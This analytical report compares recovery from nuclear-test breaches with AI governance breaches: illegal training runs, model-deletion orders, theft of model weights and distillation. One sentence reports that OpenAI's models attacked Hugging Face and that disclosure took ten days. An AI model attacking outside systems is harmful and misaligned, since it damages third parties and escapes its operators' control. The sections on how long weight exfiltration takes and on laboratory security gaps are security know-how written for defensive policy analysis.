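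South Korea and Japan had less time than the United States. In 2006, North Korea already had missiles that could reach them and lacked only a small enough warhead. Nobody outside North Korea knows exactly when it built one, but it probably did so some years before 2017.

India took longer. It exploded a device in May 1974, called it peaceful, and did not test again until May 1998. By most accounts it had no bomb that an aircraft could deliver until the late 1980s or early 1990s. Its governments were in no hurry to have weapons and chose much of this delay, so the Indian case is weak evidence of how fast a determined state could move. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and a warhead carried by a missile two years later. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945 and dropped another of the same design on Nagasaki 24 days later, because it already had the aircraft, the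 crews and a steady supply of plutonium.

The time to irreversible harm (H), measured from the first test, is probably two to ten years for a state with little bomb material and no suitable missile, but it could be a few weeks for a state that has secretly prepared everything else.

The response time (L) is also longer than the 5 to 82 days the Security Council took to pass a resolution, because a resolution is only the start of a response. In March 2013, a month after North Korea's third test, the United States ordered 14 more interceptors against long-range missiles. It finished installing them in November 2017, more than four and a half years later. An American missile defence battery in South Korea began operating about ten months after the two allies announced it in July 2016.

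If H was nearly eleven years for the United States and L was almost five, the response window was about six years. Seismologists detected the first test within the hour, but they could have taken a year and the interceptors would still have been ready. Such fast detection would matter much more against a state that had prepared as thoroughly as the United States had in 1945.

### What "recoverable" means

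North Korea's breaches were recoverable only in a limited sense. No response reversed its nuclear tests. Outside estimates now put its arsenal at about 50 warheads, and sanctions have not made it give up any.

A breach is recoverable while some response, at a bearable burden, can still restore the other states to roughly the security they had before it. The response may stop the violator from going further or offset what it has gained, for example with missile defences or a firmer American promise to protect an ally. The "earlier position" in the definition of H is the security of the other states, so a breach can be recoverable even if the violator keeps its knowledge and a few weapons. Reversal is a stricter standard, which South Africa met when it dismantled its six bombs around 1990.

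States can fail to recover from a breach even when recovery is possible. After North Korea's 2006 test, other governments had years to act, and they used some of that time to impose sanctions, deploy interceptors and coordinate military planning more closely between Washington and Seoul. The sanctions cut North Korea's trade but did not stop its weapons programme, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. South Korea is more exposed today than it was in 2006, and no response that its government would accept is likely to change that, so H has probably passed for South Korea.

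Offsetting a nuclear threat is arguably a poor kind of recovery, because interceptors can miss and one warhead that gets through could kill hundreds of thousands of people. On this view, H ended for Seoul as soon as North Korea could deliver a single bomb. That would shorten the window considerably, but other states would still have had time to act between the first test and the first deliverable warhead. A government that learns of an arsenal only after it is finished does not have that time.

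### A small test alleged years later

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had concealed its testing by decoupling, or exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

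The CTBTO's stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said they were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can detect a nuclear explosion, and that these data alone could not establish the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion. But earthquakes can produce similar signals, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station records them, so NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to a think tank's analysis cited in IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

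Instruments therefore recorded the event at once, but the accusation came more than five and a half years later. The United States may have known much earlier, so that interval does not measure the detection time (D). PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, traces the intelligence assessments to the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025. The delay after that was at least partly a choice about when to disclose them. If there was a test at all, governments without access to American intelligence still have no reliable detection of it.

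An on-site inspection might have settled the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026) reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia in November 2026. A real inspection for the alleged test would now come late, because much of the radioactive evidence decays within weeks or months.

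How much the delay matters depends on what China could have learned. Liang draws on a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, for what a violator might gain at different yields:

| Yield | Possible gains |
|---|---|
| Barely above the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself | Safety tests, some corrections to design software, confirmation of some simple fission designs |
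| Under 100 tons | Safety tests, development of simple low-yield fission weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Better implosion designs, confirmation of some untested ones, trials of compact weapons |

The same report estimated that decoupling in rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. The largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, but China's tests at Lop Nur, its old test site, took place in granite and other rock. A 300-ton explosion there might look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists may be able to detect explosions below the network's 500-ton threshold at Lop Nur, though, because they can compare a new signal with those from past explosions at the site. Liang cites two experts who think this could reveal tests of a few tons or less. A violator also can't be sure in advance how well the cavity will muffle the shock.

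China had conducted 45 tests by 1996, so one more very small test would probably add little to the threat other states face. Under Nitze's standard, which concerns militarily significant violations, the network could miss such a test and still be good enough. A series of tests at several hundred tons would be more serious, since it might help China develop compact warheads. If other states learned of the series only when those warheads appeared on missiles, they would have lost years they could have used to prepare.

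Late and disputed evidence can also cause harm. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, has argued that suspected Chinese tests justify American preparations to resume explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. If the United States tested because of an accusation that others cannot check, it could set off the round of testing that the ban exists to prevent, whether or not China had broken the ban.

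### A test by a state that already has an arsenal

If the United States, Russia or China set off a large underground explosion, every other government would know within hours. But they would not have the years between a first test and an arsenal to respond, because the arsenal already exists. Sanctions and missile defences could do little to offset thousands of American or Russian warheads. Further harm would come from newer weapons, which take years to develop and deploy, and from tests by rivals, which can come much sooner. In May 1998, Pakistan tested 17 days after India did, although the United States spent the interval trying to dissuade it.

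Such a test would therefore be recoverable only if rivals held back or could offset the gain without testing. If they tested too, they might restore the military balance but would end the moratorium. The state that tested first might even end up worse off. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up with American knowledge. The United States has conducted more than a thousand tests, so it has less to learn from another one than China does.

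### Testing policy in late 2026

None of the three powers has announced a nuclear explosion since China's last declared test in 1996, but their commitment to not testing has weakened. The United States has observed a voluntary moratorium since 1992. On 30 October 2025, President Trump said the country would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, but he did not make clear how large an explosion he meant.

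On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. NNSA (2026) described the experiment as non-nuclear and aimed especially at detecting decoupled explosions, and repeated the accusation against China. Better detection of low-yield tests would help close the gap that the Chinese case exposed, but other governments would still have to trust American data.

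Russia says it is keeping to its own moratorium. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in mid-November that Russia would take proportionate countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tested, and that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026). China has urged the United States to renew the five long-established nuclear powers' commitment to a moratorium.

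The treaty turned 30 in September with 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention testing. The presidents set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

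## Knowledge that outlasts the breach, from nuclear tests to training runs

A state that conducts a nuclear test keeps what it learned, however quickly other governments detect the explosion and respond. A company that carries out a prohibited training run also learns from it, and has the model as well. Even a timely response may therefore not fully restore the situation that existed before the breach.

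### What a nuclear test teaches

A successful test shows that the design works. It also gives designers measurements for correcting their computer models and experience that helps them judge the next design.

The measurements matter because physicists cannot calculate a nuclear explosion fully from basic laws. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that American designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, which by one estimate captured 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. The designers therefore checked each program against past tests, adjusted it, and did not use a new one until it reproduced the old results. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. Between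 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were experiments to improve such models rather than trials of a weapon.

A state learns less from a single test than this suggests. The explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, so most of the data are totals for the whole event, and several different models may fit them. After only one test, a state might not be able to tell which model was right. Results can become more useful later, though. Gusterson (2005) describes American weapons scientists, who no longer test, trying to use modern physics to understand data from the 1950s and 1960s.

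Experience takes longest to build. The people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed thought a new weapons designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and failed, because the subject was "too dynamic".

### Whether weapons knowledge can be lost

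In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that a country could, in an important sense, uninvent the bomb. Explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a diagram, can survive in a library for centuries. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, can't be fully put into words, and people mostly pass it on by working together. If weapons designers stopped work for about two generations and trained no successors, their skills might be lost. A later government would still have the drawings, but it would have to reinvent much of the bomb.

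The Soviet Union's first bomb is their best evidence. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. They spent part of that time producing plutonium, but they also had to repeat most of the experiments and learn to cast the explosives. The head of the design team first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times more. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, but in 1991, after some fifteen years of work, it still had no bomb, partly because it lacked skilled staff.

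Some of the evidence is weaker. MacKenzie acknowledges that many of the designers opposed a test ban and had an interest in describing their skills as easily lost. Every foreign programme's first test also seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skills are so hard to acquire without personal contact.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify the argument themselves. A government that knows a bomb is possible will persist where the first inventors might have given up, and it can recruit people with related skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives. It might also manage with a much cruder design. South Africa to some extent took this route, although American intelligence still knew about its programme, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

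If they are right, the need to relearn lost skills lengthens the time to irreversible harm (H) and gives others longer to notice the breach. But two generations is far longer than any government would wait to respond. Soon after a test the designers are still at work, so for practical purposes their knowledge is permanent. Loss of skill is more relevant to disarmament, and Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts it among the changes that would make giving up nuclear weapons hard to reverse.

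### Iran's "irreversible" gains

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, an interval known as breakout time. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

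France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, soon complained about what Iran was learning as well as what it was producing. In March 2021 they told the IAEA's board that some of Iran's work with enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it, gave it "irreversible knowledge gain" (UK Government, 2021). In June they applied the phrase to the production of uranium metal and to enrichment to 60 per cent, not far below weapon grade, in their *E3 statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on verification and monitoring* (UK Government, 2021). By March 2022 they were calling the gains "permanent and irreversible" (UK Government, 2022). Three months later, in their *E3 statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (UK Government, 2022), they warned that the more Iran learned, the harder it would be to return to the deal.

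The three governments were trying to make Iran stop while talks continued, so they had reason to stress the damage. But supporters and critics of a renewed deal both accepted that Iran could not unlearn what it knew, though they disagreed about how much this mattered.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Recent Irreversible Nuclear Advances* argued that a renewed deal could remove Iran's excess uranium but not its new skill in building centrifuges, producing highly enriched uranium and making uranium metal. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* reported concern that such knowledge could make a one-year breakout time impossible to restore. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA’s Nuclear Limits* expected the knowledge to affect the one-year breakout time only slightly, provided that Iran dismantled its advanced centrifuges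 and stored them under IAEA seal.

JINSA's *Iran’s Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022), from an institute that campaigned for tougher terms, estimated a breakout time of only 4.8 to 6.5 months under a revived deal. The estimate assumed Iran could keep its advanced centrifuges in storage, so destroying them or sending them abroad could have restored much of the lost time. A later set of rough calculations, strategicsimplicity's *Coming Up Short*, concluded that even a deal that removed Iran's uranium and installed centrifuges would now leave a shorter breakout time than the 2015 deal did. The likely reason is that Iran can build better centrifuges than it could in 2015.

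In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said afterwards that "you cannot undo the knowledge that you have" (RFE/RL, 2025). He thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months (Michigan Public, 2025). That November he said Iran would need time to rebuild its industrial base but still had the knowledge and material for a few weapons (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons*, 2025). In March 2026, after further attacks, he said the programme had been set back "considerably", but that war could not wipe out the knowledge, the materials or the industrial capacity (IANS, *War can't erase Iran nuclear know-how*, 2026).

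One objection is that a country can lose knowledge by losing the people who have it. The Middle East Forum's *Is It True That Iran's Nuclear Knowledge Can't Be Bombed Away?* called for a campaign to kill Iran's nuclear scientists or make them defect. But Israel has killed a number of those scientists, including in June 2025, and Grossi still thought Iran had the know-how. A programme that has run for decades has probably trained too many people for such a campaign to work.

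The Iranian case doesn't show what a state could do with knowledge alone, because Iran also has enriched uranium. In October 2025, Grossi estimated that it had about 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent (The Washington Times, 2025). That contains about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so further enrichment could yield material for up to nine bombs. Inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile. Channel 8's *Grossi* reported that Iran had halted all engagement with them and said the damage made verification physically impossible.

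Knowledge from one breach shortens the time available to deal with the next. Suppose a state needs two years to learn how to enrich uranium and one year to build a plant, and other governments need eight months to respond. At first, H is 36 months and the response window is 28 months. If the governments destroy the finished plant, the state can start again without repeating the two years of learning, so H falls to 12 months and the window to four months.

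### What a training run leaves behind

Suppose a company secretly trains a larger model than the law allows, and inspectors discover it a month after the run ends. By then the company has the weights, the training recipe, the results it measured during training, and whatever text or code the model has produced.

A model's weights are a finished product. Soviet designers worked for four years from a description of a bomb, but an engineer with suitable machines can run a copied model the same day, with hardly any of the skill that went into training it.

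The recipe for a training run consists of the code, the choice and mixture of data, and settings such as how much each step adjusts the weights. It is more explicit than a bomb design, because a computer follows code exactly and no machinist has to interpret it. Large runs still require experience. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model, its engineers reported at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, many of them after hardware failures. A rival running the same code on different chips would probably have its own problems.

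Developers can use measured results to decide what to do next time. In 2022 DeepMind published a study that used more than 400 trained models to find the best balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. The main finding was that a model should be trained on roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each number in the model. Anyone can remember that ratio after hearing it once. Failures are useful too, because a developer who knows that a method doesn't work can use its compute on something else.

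Other people can use a model's outputs to help train their own models, a practice called distillation. In 2023 a Stanford group turned a small Meta model into a passable chatbot by training it on 52,000 examples, generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Such a copy is usually worse than the original, but its makers don't need the original's weights.

| What remains | Deletion or seizure | Ban on use | Verification |
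|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Removes the copies that officials find | Could prevent large-scale use, which takes many chips | Inspectors can watch someone erase a known copy but cannot rule out others |
| Training recipe | Removes files, but engineers remember the main choices | Hard to enforce once a developer changes the details | Inspectors could compare it with the code and settings of later runs |
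| Measured results | Little effect once people know the findings | Almost unenforceable | No reliable method |
| Outputs | Works only before they spread | Might restrain established companies | Inspectors could search later training data |

When inspectors watch a company erase a model, the company could hand over a different one. The inspectors can guard against this if they recorded the file's hash earlier. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice no other file will have the same one. But they can't use the hash to find out whether there is a second copy in another country.

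Enforcing a ban on use doesn't require finding every copy of the model. Inspectors with access to a large data centre could look for the forbidden model there, and they could query a suspicious online service to see whether its answers resemble that model's. Both checks can fail. A company can retrain the model slightly so that its file no longer matches the original and its answers change, and a small user on private machines may never attract attention.

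The measured results of an illegal run are the hardest to take back. If a developer later avoids a method that failed in that run, an inspector can't tell whether it remembered the failure, guessed well or read about it elsewhere. If the developer trains a new model on the illegal model's outputs, the inspector can at least look for traces, such as phrases typical of the original model. These traces are weak evidence, because the internet is now full of chatbot text and the new model could have picked up the phrases there.

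### Orders to delete models

The closest existing remedy comes from American consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models built with data they obtained unlawfully. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, from the legal term for giving up improper gains. The FTC issued such an order against Cambridge Analytica in 2019 and another against the photo app Everalbum soon afterwards, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount. It had earlier let some violators keep algorithms built from such data.

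The Everalbum order gave the company ninety days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data. In January 2022 the company reported that it had done so. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) treats that report as showing that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but the assurance came from the company itself. A foreign government or a thief has less to fear from lying than an American company, which could face heavy penalties and might be exposed by any former employee.

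Deletion can also come very late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC opened an investigation after a newspaper article in 2019 and announced a settlement with OkCupid on 30 March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos and later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Detection took about five years, and the response took nearly seven more. Clarifai has not said how long it used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them survive.

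Derived models make it difficult to decide how far a deletion order should reach. An order that covers only the original model may leave the gain intact in another product, while one that covers everything built on the original hurts customers and developers who did nothing wrong. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* recommends that regulators consider the effects throughout the supply chain, and whether deletion would address the harm, before they order it.

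Even if a company fully obeys the order, it keeps its staff's experience and any money it has earned. The order can still punish the company by making the breach a bad investment, and it keeps that particular model out of use. That may be enough for a privacy violation, but a dangerous model is different because a single surviving copy could do most of the harm.

The remedy is also losing support in Washington. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that on the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people see such deletions as among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review past orders and try to change or withdraw any that unduly burden AI innovation. DLA Piper (2025) reported that the agency cited the plan when it revisited an order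 against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order did not involve deleting a model, but a company has less reason to fear penalties if it expects a later government to reverse them.

### Knowledge without material or compute

If violators gain lasting knowledge from every serious breach, some of the harm is irreversible as soon as the test or training run succeeds. A prohibition would then have to prevent breaches, because no later response could fully restore the earlier position.

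The usual reply is that knowledge alone does limited harm. The American government published an outline of the atomic bomb project in 1945, and university students have since drafted roughly workable designs from public documents. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to get. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists money, processing plants and institutions that can run a huge construction project among the other requirements. Similarly, a laboratory may know exactly how to train a frontier model but be unable to do it without thousands of chips. By this reasoning, H ends only when the violator has both the knowledge and the means to use it, and other governments can still control the means.

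The reply is persuasive for a first bomb, but knowledge can also reduce the material a state needs. A skilled designer may need much less plutonium than the IAEA's eight kilograms. In AI, better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute, so a limit on training compute that works today may be too high in a few years.

Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Twenty-five H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a two-terabyte model, and a few more would provide the extra memory needed to run it. The month-long training run described earlier used ten thousand chips. A government that controls only the largest data centres might stop a violator from repeating an illegal run, but it would probably not stop anyone from using a copy of the weights.

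## Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights avoids almost all the cost of developing the model. In its study of how to protect weights, the American research institute RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, which is the design of the network that uses the weights. Many employees of a laboratory know the architecture, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

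### The stages of a theft

A theft starts when someone gains access, for example when an intruder gets into the laboratory's systems with a stolen password or an employee agrees to help an outsider. RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting software flaws to an armed break-in, and found that attackers had already used most of them against real targets. Once inside, an intruder may spend weeks locating the weights. During that time the laboratory can still recover completely by shutting the intruder out and repairing the weakness.

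The intruder then copies the weights, often within the laboratory's network, and transfers the copy to a machine outside it. Until the transfer finishes, the laboratory can delete the copy or cut the connection. Part of a model is worth much less than the whole because each layer depends on the output of the one before, so stopping the transfer at 90 per cent would probably still defeat the theft. Once the whole file is outside, the laboratory has usually lost control of it permanently, even if the police seize the receiving machine within hours.

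After removal, the thief runs the model (first use) and other people get copies (onward spread). The laboratory can't recover the file by then, but the time to irreversible harm (H) isn't always over, because people outside the laboratory may still be able to limit what the thief gains. Their chances depend mainly on who holds the copy.

A state that steals a model for its own use has good reasons to keep it secret, since sharing it would give away the advantage and might expose the theft. If the victim's government finds out, it knows whom to threaten or bargain with. It can also restrict the thief's chip supply and strengthen the computer systems the thief is likely to attack. H could then last for weeks or months after removal, much as other states can still respond after a nuclear test.

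Public release leaves far less time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can recall all the copies of a model once its weights are available for download. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere, and no single holder exists to bargain with. H probably ends within hours or days, as soon as a few people who intend to misuse the model have downloaded it.

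A public release of model weights is easy to detect, but a state's secret copy may never be discovered. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Journalists soon reported the leak, but Meta could not get the copies back. A secret theft can also lead to a public release if the thief guards the weights less carefully than the laboratory did.

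### How long copying takes

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send it. The table gives transfer times for a range of file sizes and connection speeds. All the sizes and speeds are assumptions, and the times leave out interruptions.

| Assumed rate | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes | 5.6 terabytes |
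|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 1.9 days | 5.2 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 19 days | 52 days |

The largest file is the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that has 2.8 trillion weights according to the investor Tunguz, at two bytes per weight. Its developer publishes the weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but the file gives an idea of how big current models are. Storing each weight in half a byte would shrink the file to 1.4 terabytes and cut the transfer time at one gigabit a second from twelve hours to about three, though the model would perform somewhat worse.

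These times are short compared with a detection time (D) of days. Working out what happened can then take more days. In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, that OpenAI's models had attacked it (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). In ten days, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send a one-terabyte file more than a hundred times.

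A slower connection can make the same detection time short enough to stop a theft before it is complete. Suppose a laboratory needs three days from the start of a transfer to notice it and one more day to stop it. The transfer then has to take longer than four days, so the rate for one terabyte has to be below about 23 megabits a second. If the laboratory needs three weeks to notice, the limit falls to about 4 megabits a second.

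Whether a laboratory can work under such a limit depends on what it sends out. Text needs little bandwidth. A service that produced a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send only 32 megabits a second. A thief who took over the whole connection could copy out a terabyte in about three days, but customers would notice at once that the service had stopped. A thief who used 1 per cent of it would need more than nine months. But real laboratories also send images and video, and they copy models between data centres. Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed thought such limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work. A network limit also would not stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building.

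The table gives only the transfer time. If unauthorised access is already a breach, D and H both start when the intruder gets in, and a thief who spends a month looking for the weights gives the laboratory a month to notice. That extra time helps only if somebody is watching for intruders. RAND noted that most long-running intrusions by capable attackers go undiscovered for years.

### Security levels at AI laboratories

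RAND's study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defined five security levels according to which attackers a laboratory could probably stop. It also recommended a minimum number of independent layers of defence at the higher levels, so that the failure of one layer would not expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers that the laboratory can probably stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
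| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to reach. It thought nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and introduce. RAND's more urgent advice was to keep the weights in fewer places, give fewer people access to them, and prepare for dishonest insiders. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about defending against states. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

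The laboratories have since made security promises of varying strength. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced measures against sophisticated non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data. Its policy at the time did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted the company. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

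Some of the promises depend on what the models can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to make theft very hard for non-state attackers, and eventually for states, once its models showed proficiency in certain dangerous areas. The assessment gave this promise 0 per cent for measurable security thresholds because it contained no numbers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years, so a developer that waits for evidence of danger may have to leave a dangerous model poorly protected in the meantime.

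Outsiders can only guess what level the laboratories have reached. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but acknowledged that no laboratory had said so publicly. If the estimate is right, a state has a fair chance of stealing weights from most of them with even a routine effort. Deterrence by denial would be weak against such states, and the laboratories would have to detect a theft within hours.

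According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an undated commentary, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard that companies could adopt, while the laboratories' security teams try not to slow development. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes hardware that would physically protect the weights, but it counts protection against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. These measures are irrelevant to models whose developers publish the weights, as most leading Chinese developers do.

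### Known thefts and copying through outputs

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and nobody appears to have confirmed one since. RAND counted at least one frontier model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. The two were LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks seem to have come from people who had permission to use the models.

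At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to access their model weights illegally. Alper reported on his letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* and wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known, but named none. Khanna's request suggests that even Congress lacks a full record.

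The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the security officials RAND interviewed said that most major state operations they knew of had never become public. A laboratory that discovered a theft might also prefer to keep it secret. But so many governments, journalists and investors are interested in these companies that a long series of successful thefts would probably have produced at least one public case.

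Companies have disclosed much more about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer might also reach. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* also reports that OpenAI, in a letter to the House select committee that month, accused Chinese companies of reaching its models through intermediaries to get round its restrictions.

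The US government has since made similar accusations. In September three American security agencies warned that six companies based in China had copied capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities taken from American models. That conclusion may be overstated, because Chinese laboratories have also published important methods and the American companies have a commercial interest in the accusation. But it would be hard to explain the scale that Anthropic described as ordinary use.

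None of these campaigns is evidence that anyone has stolen weights. Whoever distils a model still has to pay for training. The laboratory also has a better chance of responding in time, because the copying continues over weeks or months through a service that the laboratory runs and can monitor. If it closes the accounts halfway through, it can't recover the answers it has already given, but it may prevent much of the remaining harm.

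### Whether a stolen model loses its value

The harm from a theft may be less permanent than the loss of the file, because the thief needs chips to run the model and the model soon falls behind newer ones.

The need for chips does little to prevent small-scale use of stolen weights, because many companies could buy or rent the few dozen chips that a two-terabyte model requires. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about $7 per million words. A thief who wanted to serve millions of people or run a huge number of copies at once would need large data centres, which other governments can more easily detect and deny chips to. The need for chips is much less of an obstacle for a state that already has such data centres.

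A stronger reason to discount theft is that stolen models soon become outdated. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that since January the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the gap was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Someone who steals a model on its release day may therefore gain only what anyone can download four months later. If the laboratory takes six months to discover the theft, the thief has already lost most of that lead.

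Better training methods also help competitors without the stolen weights catch up, because training an equally good model takes less compute over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months.

Four months is probably near the low end of the plausible range. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap on the same index at three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but warns that the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. The analysis *how far behind are open models* found that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. All these estimates compare released models,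 whereas a thief inside a laboratory might take an unreleased one.

It is therefore hard to see how stealing a single model could erase years of advantage, as *AI Security Priorities* warns it could. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The thief can also train a new model on the stolen model's answers, and so keep part of the gain after the stolen model is out of date. No laboratory can prevent this by closing the thief's accounts.

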